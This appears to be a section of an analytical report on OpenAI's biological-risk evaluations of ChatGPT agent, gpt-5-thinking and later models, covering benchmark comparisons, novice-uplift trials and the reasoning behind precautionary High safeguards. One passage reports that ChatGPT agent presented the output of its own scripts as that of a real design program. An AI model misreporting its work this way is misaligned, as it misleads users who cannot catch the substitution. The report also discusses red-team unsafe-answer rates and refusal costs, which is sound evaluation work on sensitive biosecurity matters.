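### Where each model beat, matched or trailed o3

The next table sets the two models against o3. On the software tasks, the figures for gpt-5-thinking compare helpful-only versions.

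| Test | ChatGPT agent against o3 | gpt-5-thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Both above 20% at every stage | No gain claimed |
| Virology troubleshooting | No gain | Matched (41.4% and 42.0%) |
| ProtocolQA | Beat | Trailed the agent; no gain on o3 claimed |
| Tacit knowledge | Trailed | Trailed |
| TroubleshootingBench | Not among the July tests | Beat, by one point |
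| Human pathogens | Trailed, during the fault | Trailed (53.7% and 58.3%) |
| Molecular biology | Trailed, during the fault | Roughly matched (48.0% and 49.2%) |
| World-Class Biology | Beat, on ten selected questions | Beat slightly (47.6% and 44.1%) |
| DNA fragment design | Near-perfect, as o3 was in August | Roughly matched (0.975 and 1.000) |
| Pathogen acquisition, on paper | Got further than earlier models | Not reported |
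| Screening of DNA orders | Not reported | Beat (0.579 and 0.493) |
| Laboratory robot | Not reported | Trailed (0.15 and 0.22) |
| Long virology design exercise | Not reported | Matched (0.825 and 0.830) |

The evidence for a step beyond o3 is stronger for ChatGPT agent than for gpt-5-thinking. The agent's gains are consistent, since nearly all of them involve searching for and combining sources. The gains of gpt-5-thinking are small and scattered, with losses of similar size on other tests.

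AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an independent reading of the July card, also concluded that the agent performed similarly to past models. One of those models, o3, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions within their own specialties, and OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 gave no meaningful uplift. AI Lab Watch argued that if scores like these were a reason for concern in July, they were already one in April, and that otherwise something other than the scores has to justify treating the two models differently.

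Readers would need to know what result OpenAI would have found alarming, but AI Lab Watch called this very unclear. Reed and colleagues found that OpenAI, in the o3 card, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in comparable reports, had not stated concretely which results would have overturned their conclusions about a model's capability.

### Why the scores are lower bounds

OpenAI tried to bring out its models' full abilities with special training, better prompts and software built around them. It still treats the results as a lower bound, because longer runs or further training might produce higher scores.

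On the human pathogen test, the helpful-only versions, which were meant to reveal the models' full ability, scored lower than the versions with ordinary training. Gpt-5-thinking scored 42.9% in its helpful-only version and 53.7% with ordinary training, and o3 scored 46.0% and 58.3%. Models rarely refused these questions, so removing refusals could do little to raise scores. Training a model not to refuse seems to have reduced its skill somewhat, though the two versions of gpt-5-thinking were also from different dates, 13 and 26 July.

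Feedback from real equipment can also raise performance. In June 2025, SecureBio had o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, write instructions for a real laboratory robot to do a routine DNA assembly with a commercial kit and harmless material. When the instructions produced an error, a human assistant passed the message back and the model corrected its code. All three attempts worked, which Liu and colleagues confirmed by sequencing the DNA. The success rate was lower in simulation, where the model did not always check its own work.

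OpenAI ran its August tests at a higher level of detail than its API then allowed customers to use. It also tested gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that runs more computation in parallel, because the extra computation can raise some scores and the model was already near the threshold.

Contamination can inflate a score, while weak prompting lowers it, and the two errors do not cancel predictably. Only the tests with unpublished questions, such as the tacit-knowledge set, are reasonably safe from contamination.

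### What the scores leave unknown about novices

All the human baselines come from experts, and a model can score below experts and still help a novice a great deal. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* argued for this reason that o1-preview's ProtocolQA result was no real evidence that the model couldn't meaningfully assist a novice. The same applies to the later models, which also scored below the experts on that test.

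High scores are just as hard to carry over to the laboratory. The best evidence of GPT-5 improving real experiments came in December 2025, when OpenAI worked with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), the model suggested changes to laboratory protocols, scientists carried them out and reported the results, and the model then proposed further changes. This shows that the model's suggestions can work in practice, but trained scientists did the physical work, and a novice might not have produced usable results.

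The software tasks cover a small part of what an attacker would need, and SecureBio wrote that its findings "do not indicate that AI has definitively lowered the threshold for bioweapon development". In *SecureBio AI*, a review of the organisation's work in 2025, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call it an open question how benchmark scores translate into changes in real-world risk.

For a novice, the failures may be the most telling results. ChatGPT agent presented the output of its own scripts as that of a real design program. An expert could catch the substitution, but a novice probably would not, and could carry the false result into the next step. None of the written tests measures how often that would happen, or how often a persistent novice would recover.

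## Studies of whether novices gain real help

Before launch, OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent with people who had no biology training, using written quizzes rather than laboratory work. Seven months later, an outside group published the first large trial in which novices did laboratory work with AI help. Neither study found a large benefit, though neither ruled out a smaller one.

### The quizzes in the ChatGPT agent card

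OpenAI ran the quiz study in two waves. The first used experienced red teamers with no background in biosafety to check the method. For the second, a vendor supplied novices, who were contractors from science and engineering fields other than biology. They played the role of someone trying to create a biohazard without knowing how.

Participants spent at least a day getting used to the agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, one with search engines and other ordinary resources but no language model, and the other with ChatGPT agent. The quizzes asked for 10 to 15 long answers about producing abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax. OpenAI marked the answers against a rubric that gave partial credit for being specific and complete.

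The table gives OpenAI's average scores with 95% confidence intervals. The last column gives the effect size d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. OpenAI did not publish these effect sizes, but they can be calculated from the intervals.

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
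| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (n = 38) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (n = 48) | +5.8 points | about 0.26 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (n = 48) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (n = 33) | −0.9 points | about −0.03 |

### How large an effect the quizzes rule out

OpenAI designed the study to detect an effect of d = 0.6, which it calls large, though by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An effect of that size would have been a gain of about 14 percentage points on the abrin quiz and 16 on the anthrax quiz.

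For abrin, the effect size can be recovered as follows:

1. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. The standard errors are therefore 4.3 / 1.96 ≈ 2.2 points without the agent and 7.9 / 1.96 ≈ 4.0 points with it.
2. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n. The standard deviations are therefore about 13.5 points without the agent and 27.9 with it.
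3. Pooling the two, weighted by group size, gives about 22.7 points.
4. Dividing the 5.8-point difference by 22.7 gives d ≈ 0.26.

The same steps for anthrax give a pooled standard deviation of about 27.1 points and d ≈ −0.03.

This calculation assumes that different people took each quiz with and without the agent, as the sample sizes suggest. Some participants apparently took the abrin quiz unaided and the anthrax quiz with the agent, while the rest did the reverse. That would explain why 48 people appear in both the unaided anthrax group and the assisted abrin group.

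OpenAI then ran a one-sided superiority test to check whether the true effect was larger than 0.6. A small p-value would have been evidence that it was, but the p-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. If the true effect had been exactly 0.6, a study like this one would have shown a bigger gain than OpenAI saw about 95% of the time for abrin and 99% of the time for anthrax, so the results are evidence against an effect that large. Running the same test on the recovered figures gives about 0.96 and just over 0.99, so the reconstruction is probably close to what OpenAI did.

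The test cannot show that the agent had no effect, because the result would usually have been non-significant even if the true effect were d = 0.3 or 0.5. For abrin, the 95% interval around the difference runs from about −3 to +15 points (d ≈ −0.14 to 0.65), which includes both no effect and a medium effect of 0.5. With groups this small, an ordinary one-sided test for any benefit would detect a true effect of 0.26 only about a third of the time. The anthrax result is more reassuring, since the upper end of its interval is about d = 0.42.

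The abrin scores were spread about twice as widely with the agent as without it, so a few participants may have gained a lot while others gained nothing or did worse. That would matter because a small number of persistent people could be enough to meet the threshold. But the anthrax scores had almost the same spread with and without the agent, and OpenAI did not publish individual results, so the wider spread for abrin may be chance. The difference in spread also means that d for abrin depends on which standard deviation is used as the divisor. Using the unaided group's alone would give 0.43.

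Later in the card, OpenAI used the study to argue that users were unlikely to extract dangerous content bit by bit, because novices "were unable to gain significant uplift". That claim goes further than the study, which tested only for an effect above 0.6.

### Working safeguards could explain the result

Participants used a pre-release version of the agent's ordinary web interface, with its safeguards on. A small gain could therefore mean either that the agent offered little more help than a search engine, or that the safeguards blocked much of the help it could have given. OpenAI could have distinguished between these explanations by giving a third group the helpful-only version. If that group had scored well above the people using the ordinary product, the safeguards would have been the reason for the small gain.

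OpenAI calls the study a "safeguard test," and as one it is modestly useful evidence that the product was safe to release. It provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT agent had crossed the High threshold.

The quizzes are also a weak test of persistence, since the contractors had only an hour for each, and a good written answer doesn't show that someone could do the laboratory work. OpenAI says the exercise provides "some additional reassurance" but acknowledges that it imperfectly represents real conditions.

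### The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested physical work directly. Their trial ran for eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, run by the research nonprofit Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone (76) or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77). Participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions.

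Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They were probably closer to the framework's novice, who has a basic relevant background, than OpenAI's contractors from outside biology were.

The five tasks modelled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions. They worked alone, chose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

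The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task alongside it:

| Task | Internet plus models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (preliminary) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
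| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with the models completed the core tasks, compared with five without them. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

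The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Like OpenAI's quizzes, the trial was much better at ruling out a large effect than a moderate one.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. This result deserves less weight than the main measure because the researchers chose the analysis after the success rates had turned out so low. The estimate is also for a single task in a fully equipped laboratory, and making a weapon would require far more.

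People with the models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they grew cells about six days sooner. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group managed the cell task, against 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference.

The benefit was small even for models that outscored experts on written tests. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows physical technique better than text does. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, and heavy users of the models did no better at the cell task than light users. Models also often gave wrong advice on which DNA pieces and materials to use. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the other group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

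In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that missing tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. The trial is therefore less reassuring about later models. Hands-on skill may stay hard to teach through text, but better models can give more accurate advice, and by 2026 newer ones were doing so.

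Novices gained far more from AI on tasks done entirely at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of such tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models in that study included o3, which was also available in the laboratory trial.

### How far the trial bears on the 2025 decisions

The trial ended two weeks after GPT-5's release, and the results came out the following February, so OpenAI could not have used them in either decision.

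Most of the trial also took place before GPT-5 was available. At the start, participants could use OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5 was added on day 28, for the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and ChatGPT agent is not listed. The trial is therefore mainly evidence about o3 and its contemporaries, and OpenAI had already placed o3 below High.

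It seems reasonable to apply some of the result to gpt-5-thinking, which scored close to o3 on most biology tests. Applying it to ChatGPT agent is harder because that system's advantage was in finding and combining scattered sources, which might have helped the participants who struggled to choose the right materials.

The trial comes closer to the High definition than OpenAI's quizzes do in one respect. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, so the result better reflects what the models could do, though they may have kept their training to refuse some requests. The comparison group had no AI, not even the summaries that search engines now offer, which roughly matches the framework's baseline of 2021 tools.

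Other features make it hard to say whether the trial understates or overstates the danger. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to join the steps into one process. An attacker would not have these advantages, but could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and get outside help. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

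The trial is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it had no definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices. It does not show that the models were below High, because the definition of High doesn't specify how large a gain must be to count as "meaningful", and a 1.4-fold gain could qualify.

Forecasters overestimated both what novices could do unaided and how much AI would help. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to predict the main result. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

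After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a small change given how much they had overestimated the effect of AI, and 30 of the 65 who answered again did not change their estimate. Many of them probably thought that other obstacles mattered more.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, described the trial's practical lessons. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running similar trials about twice a year to check the results of quicker benchmarks, since no developer could run one before every release.

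### OpenAI's own laboratory studies

By November 2026, OpenAI had published no results under its own name from the laboratory studies of novices that it mentioned in its June 2025 post. OpenAI may have been referring partly to the Active Site trial, which began eight days after the post. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, helped pay for that trial, and Hong and colleagues thank three OpenAI employees for helping to design and run it. But neither OpenAI nor the researchers have said that it was one of the studies mentioned in the post.

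OpenAI's work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, led to a published study, but it was narrower than the one planned. When OpenAI (2024) announced the partnership, it planned to test how GPT-4o's vision and voice could help both experts and novices do standard laboratory tasks.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to get harmless bacteria to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five could use the internet and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model older than o3, while the other five had only the internet.

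On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the counts were four and three. Laboratory analysis confirmed the product for three people in the o1 group and two in the other. The groups never differed by more than two people. If o1 made no difference and four of the ten were going to finish on the first attempt regardless, a split at least this favourable to the o1 group would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

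Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers call the study a pilot, say it was too small for a statistically significant result, and describe the outcome as consistent with uplift.

Their observations are more informative than the counts. In early runs, volunteers found the voice and video version of ChatGPT distracting and mostly used text. That version also kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, although users complained that its long answers slowed them down. The researchers suggest that developers could limit misuse at the point where models give instructions for operating laboratory equipment.

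Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) summarised the study on 2 July, saying the findings showed "ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". OpenAI therefore probably knew the broad outcome when it decided on ChatGPT agent two weeks later. The agent's system card does not mention the study, and a ten-person pilot of an older model could not have settled the question.

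OpenAI's later laboratory publications did not test novices. *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes December 2025 experiments in which GPT-5 made one DNA-cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data without human participants.

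### Trials with 2026 models

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models was public by November 2026. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares earlier human studies, lists only three done in a laboratory: the Active Site trial, a ten-person pilot whose description matches the Los Alamos study, and an eight-person Anthropic study in 2025 that found no evidence of uplift.

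The nearest equivalent with newer models is a planning exercise in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The AI company Reflection compared how much its Beam model and Kimi K3, another developer's model, helped novices write a plan for reconstructing a virus. The study was small, its results were not statistically significant, and Reflection did not check whether the plans would work in a laboratory. The company says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

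Forecasters expected a repeat of the Active Site trial to produce similar results. Parry and colleagues report a median prediction that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% by 2030. But the forecasters made those predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how often the 2025 models had given participants the wrong advice.

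## Why OpenAI acted without proof, and how later models were treated

When OpenAI turned on its High safeguards for ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking, it had no laboratory evidence of how much either model helped novices, and it gave a different reason each time. In July it argued that ChatGPT agent might have crossed the threshold through a series of small gains. In August it wrote that gpt-5-thinking was only close to the threshold, and that the safeguards were mainly preparation for later versions.

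### The argument for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI explained the July decision in a few sentences of the agent's system card. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. OpenAI's previous models were "already on the cusp" of High.
2. ChatGPT agent was an incremental improvement on them.
3. Each recent gain may look minor, but several together can carry a model across the threshold.
4. Test scores show the least that a model can do, so its real ability may be higher.
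5. Releasing a High model without safeguards would do more damage than putting safeguards on a model that didn't need them.

OpenAI's conclusion depends on comparing the damage from acting with the damage from waiting, because uncertainty alone doesn't favor either. The card never spells out this comparison. OpenAI came closest in June, when it called it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding on safeguards.

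Several small gains can carry a model past the High threshold without any single comparison detecting a change. Suppose the threshold is at 100 on some scale of capability, o3 is at 90, each release adds 4 points, and the tests can't reliably detect a gain smaller than 5. A developer that compares each model only with the one before will report no clear change three times in a row, and the third model will be at 102. Measuring every model against the same fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI's definition of High uses the tools of 2021 as a baseline, but the written tests don't, and testers mostly compared the agent with o3.

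The argument is weaker on timing, because OpenAI could have said almost the same thing about o3 in April or deep research in February. Accumulating gains are a reason to apply safeguards at some point, but OpenAI didn't explain why that point was July.

Every test of every model gives only a lower bound on its ability, so if that were reason enough for a High designation, OpenAI would have to treat all its models as High. The point matters when a model's measured ability is already near the threshold, since a little untapped ability could then be enough to cross it. Better prompting might draw more knowledge out of the agent, but a novice would still have to use that knowledge in the lab. Test scores therefore don't set a lower bound on how much the agent helps, and the Active Site trial later found no large benefit from models that had outscored experts on written tests.

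Two OpenAI employees defended the decision in public. One of them, Boaz Barak, conceded that the company couldn't be sure the agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but said that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", Nolan reported. He argued that an agent without them could narrow the gap in knowledge and give advice closer to an expert's. His argument fits the opinions of OpenAI's invited specialists better than it fits the benchmarks, on which the agent often did no better than o3.

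Keren Gu, a safety researcher, wrote at launch that OpenAI classifies a model as High if it could significantly lower the barriers to biological misuse before any safety controls are applied, "even if risk isn't certain". This standard is looser than the framework's, under which a High model "can" give novices meaningful help. If OpenAI applies Gu's reading, classifying a model as High hardly differs from treating it as High. Barak and Gu both described the agent as "classified" as High, the word the press also used. Gu also wrote that the preparedness team had previously analysed capabilities and planned safeguards, and that the safeguards were now "an operational requirement".

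### The argument for gpt-5-thinking

Three weeks later, OpenAI repeated that it had no definitive evidence and wrote that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" of High. It treated the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates to gpt-5-thinking", which might make the model more capable.

This argument starts from a model that is close to the threshold and that OpenAI intends to keep improving. It also depends on an assumption OpenAI left unstated, that safeguards need staff, software and practice before they work well. If OpenAI waited until an update crossed the threshold, it would be running the safeguards for the first time just when they were needed. So it should start running them on the weaker model.

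The assumption seems reasonable. Gpt-5-thinking was the first model OpenAI treated as High that outside developers could build into their own products, so OpenAI may not know whether a suspicious request comes from a developer or from one of the developer's users. A company is likely to find the faults in its procedures for handling such requests only by using them. The safeguards also took less work the second time, because OpenAI reused the filtering models it had built for the agent.

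If no stronger model ever followed, the July argument would still be a reason to protect ChatGPT agent, since the agent might already be over the threshold, but the readiness argument would give no reason to protect gpt-5-thinking. The readiness argument also depends little on test scores, which may be why OpenAI applied the label despite a near tie with o3. But the word "primarily" allows for other reasons, and the July argument is probably one of them.

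By March 2026, OpenAI was applying the safeguards described in the GPT-5 card to gpt-5.4-thinking, so the preparation was at least used.

### When precaution pays

Failing to notice that a model has crossed the threshold is worse than adding needless safeguards only for some combinations of probabilities and costs. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, L the expected harm over a year if it has crossed and OpenAI releases it without safeguards, r the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C the yearly cost of the safeguards, including the burden on biologists whose legitimate questions go unanswered.

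The expected loss is pL without safeguards and C + p(1 − r)L with them. The safeguards are worth having when prL > C, or p > C/(rL).

Suppose an attack would cause $200 billion in damage. OpenAI counts damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars as severe harm, but the other numbers in this example are invented. If an unprotected High model raises the chance of such an attack by 0.5 percentage points a year, the expected harm L is $1 billion a year. If the safeguards cost $50 million a year and prevent 80% of that harm, they pay for themselves once p, the probability that the model is High, exceeds 6.25%.

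| Case | p | Added yearly chance of an attack | r | Expected harm avoided | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 0.5% | 80% | $80 million | Yes |
| Model further from the threshold | 2% | 0.5% | 80% | $16 million | No |
| Attack much less likely | 10% | 0.05% | 80% | $8 million | No |
| Safeguards easier to defeat | 10% | 0.5% | 40% | $40 million | No |

In the starting case, OpenAI could think the model was 90% likely to be below the threshold and still be right to apply safeguards. This is the best defence of acting without definitive evidence. Waiting for proof amounts to setting the cut-off for p near 100%, which makes sense only if the burden of the safeguards is nearly as great as the harm they prevent.

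The case is also fragile. Nobody knows p, the added chance of an attack, to within a factor of ten, and an error of that size is enough to reverse the answer. Someone who assumes a large enough L can justify almost any precaution, even on models nowhere near the threshold. The claim that a model is "on the cusp" matters so much because it gives a reason to think p isn't tiny.

The quality of the safeguards and the behavior of other companies matter as much as the probability that a model has crossed the threshold. If an attacker can get the same help from another developer's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent much less harm, and r falls. Grok 4 scored about as well as gpt-5-thinking on several of SecureBio's tests, so this is a practical concern, although not every attacker will find the other model or switch to it.

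As for C, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some idea of what biologists lose. Astra, released in September 2026, scored 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench, or 63.5% if refusals count as correct, so it must have declined to answer at least 15% of the questions. Some of the questions concern virology, so some of the refusals may have been justified.

Precaution also has a drawback that is harder to measure, because it gives OpenAI less reason to pay for laboratory trials of whether a model crossed the High threshold. If the company applies High safeguards whatever the evidence, the result of a trial no longer affects how the model is released.

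### Was o3 under-protected, or GPT-5 over-protected?

Gpt-5-thinking scored about the same as o3 on most biology tests, yet OpenAI had placed o3 below High in April. BGR reported that in June OpenAI still described o3 as "below the High capability threshold". In August, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking the safeguards of a High model. If the two were about equally capable, OpenAI seems to have either left o3 with too few safeguards for almost four months or given gpt-5-thinking more than it needed.

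OpenAI's o3 had less protection than gpt-5-thinking, but it had some, because OpenAI had added early versions of its biology safeguards by June. OpenAI tested both models, without outside filters, on difficult prompts written by red teamers with biology PhDs. O3 gave unsafe answers about 17% of the time, and gpt-5-thinking about 8%.

OpenAI's best reply is to accept that gpt-5-thinking had more protection than it needed, and to say that this was the plan if the purpose was readiness. OpenAI presented gpt-5-thinking as o3's successor and expected to keep updating it. The two models were equally capable, but only gpt-5-thinking was going to improve, so it could be reasonable to treat them differently. OpenAI can add that when it released o3 in April, it did not yet have the full set of safeguards, which it first deployed with ChatGPT agent.

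That reply works for the period up to July, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would leave o3 without the full set after that. The July argument was that a model near the threshold may have crossed it unnoticed, and OpenAI said o3 was one of the models near it. In the calculation above, p was about the same for o3 as for gpt-5-thinking, and the extra cost had fallen because the filters already existed. To be consistent, OpenAI would have had to extend the filters to o3 or withdraw it.

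In August, OpenAI wrote that the new protections covered all traffic to gpt-5-thinking, including its "pro" setting, and to gpt-5-thinking-mini. It did not list o3, and neither launch document makes clear whether o3 received the full set later. OpenAI also seems not to have reopened its April finding on o3 and o4-mini when it made its July decision on ChatGPT agent. A table in the agent's card labels o4-mini "not a High capability model in biology".

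Another possible explanation for the different decisions is that OpenAI learned something between April and July that the scores don't capture, for example from the specialists who tested the agent by hand. SecureBio's testers were most impressed by the agent's ability to search and combine sources, which would help justify treating it differently from o3. This would be a much weaker reason for the decision on gpt-5-thinking, because the specialists were testing the agent.

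### Biology in the later system cards

OpenAI kept the precautionary label as it updated the GPT-5 series. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), it wrote that it was "continuing to treat" the model as High in biology and chemistry, as it had gpt-5.2-thinking. The biology assessment no longer includes the sentence about definitive evidence, and it gives no new argument for the label. OpenAI had justified the label in August 2025, but by March 2026 it was the default for the series.

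The test results hadn't changed much either. Gpt-5.4-thinking scored slightly above earlier models on TroubleshootingBench, and every model still scored below the experts' consensus on ProtocolQA. On the tacit-knowledge questions, the newer models passed the experts' consensus of 80% only if OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. It does this because a model that refuses may well be able to answer correctly, and it treats the adjusted score as an upper bound.

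For Astra, six months later, OpenAI compared four of its tests with indicative thresholds based on expert scores:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, one of them only after the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI warned that the tacit-knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, the point at which strong models all score high and a test can no longer be used to distinguish between them. It said it might retire both.

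OpenAI described the result in two ways in the same card. At the start of its preparedness assessment, it wrote that it had "determined that Astra reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry. Read alone, this means that the model crossed the threshold, which OpenAI did not say in the cards for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 or GPT-5.4 Thinking. But in the detailed biology assessment, OpenAI concluded from the test scores that its models should be "precautionarily treated as High", and added that laboratory studies of uplift "may ultimately change this conclusion". The second version is probably more accurate because it includes the reasoning. If so, more than a year after the first designation, OpenAI had still not claimed to have shown that a model gives novices meaningful help.

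The remark about laboratory studies is still a change. When OpenAI explained the two 2025 decisions, it did not mention that evidence might lead it to lift the label. By 2026 the label had become something like a presumption that a good enough laboratory study could overturn.

Astra's thresholds can also be applied to o3. In SecureBio's 2025 tests, o3 and gpt-5-thinking scored 42.0% and 41.4% on the virology questions, so both would have passed a threshold of 31%. Both would have failed ProtocolQA. On tacit knowledge, both scored between 63% and 80%. They would have failed the threshold OpenAI chose, the experts' consensus score, but passed if OpenAI had used the 80th-percentile expert's score, as it did for the other three tests. A threshold could have separated the two models only on TroubleshootingBench, where their scores differed by one percentage point. OpenAI's own later standard therefore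 gives almost no reason to treat the two models differently.

OpenAI decided that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical" in biology after it scored below the indicative threshold on each of four tests. The tests, three of them new, required the model to predict unpublished or held-out results of laboratory experiments, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. OpenAI had consulted 14 outside experts on three of the thresholds but called all four preliminary, so the margin is less certain than it appears from the scores.

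### The same label in cybersecurity

In February 2026 OpenAI also treated a model as High outside biology, in cybersecurity. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which is designed for writing software. OpenAI did the same in March for gpt-5.4-thinking, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. A model is High in this category if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

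OpenAI's reasoning was more explicit for cybersecurity than it had been for biology. The company examined past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It chose a benchmark for each skill and set what it calls a canary threshold on it. OpenAI calls strong results on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, so the benchmarks can rule it out but can't confirm it. When gpt-5.4-thinking passed all three, OpenAI treated it as High "even though we cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities".

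The July 2025 argument left open when the High label should start to apply. Under this standard, it applies from the first model that OpenAI can't rule out as High. OpenAI used the same standard in the AI self-improvement category, where it withheld the label from gpt-5.4-thinking because it judged that the model had no plausible chance of reaching High.

OpenAI doesn't strictly apply this rule to biology. Astra missed the threshold on ProtocolQA, which would have ruled it out if High required passing every test, but OpenAI treated it as High based on the other three results. The biological standard is therefore the more cautious of the two. That may be sensible, since the written tests reveal little about novices, but OpenAI hasn't said how many of the four tests a model would have to fail before it was no longer treated as High.

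The first provisional judgement to be confirmed was also in cybersecurity. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, one level above its assessment of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It strengthened its internal controls and paused work on Astra that didn't meet them. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

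That took less than a month, whereas whether any model had crossed the High threshold in biology had been an open question since July 2025. Part of the reason is that the two thresholds require different kinds of evidence. One way to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and testers can watch a model do that on a computer. The High threshold in biology concerns what novices can make with a model's help, so testing it takes people, a laboratory and months of work.

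## Which GPT-5 models were covered and which were not

GPT-5 launched in six versions, and OpenAI listed biological safeguards for three of them: gpt-5-thinking, the same model in its "pro" setting, and gpt-5-thinking-mini. It listed none for the two fast models, one of which answers most questions in ChatGPT, or for gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest reasoning model.

| Model | Successor to | Did OpenAI treat it as High? | Biological safeguards OpenAI listed |
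|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Yes | Biology training, filters on all traffic, account enforcement, API rules |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | o3 Pro | Yes, as a setting of gpt-5-thinking | Same training and filters |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Not named | Same as gpt-5-thinking |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | Not named | None |
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | Not named | None |
| gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Not named | None |

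A model marked "None" still had some protection, because OpenAI trained all the GPT-5 models to give a safe, general answer to a risky question where possible, instead of choosing between full help and a refusal. OpenAI may also have run filters that it didn't list.

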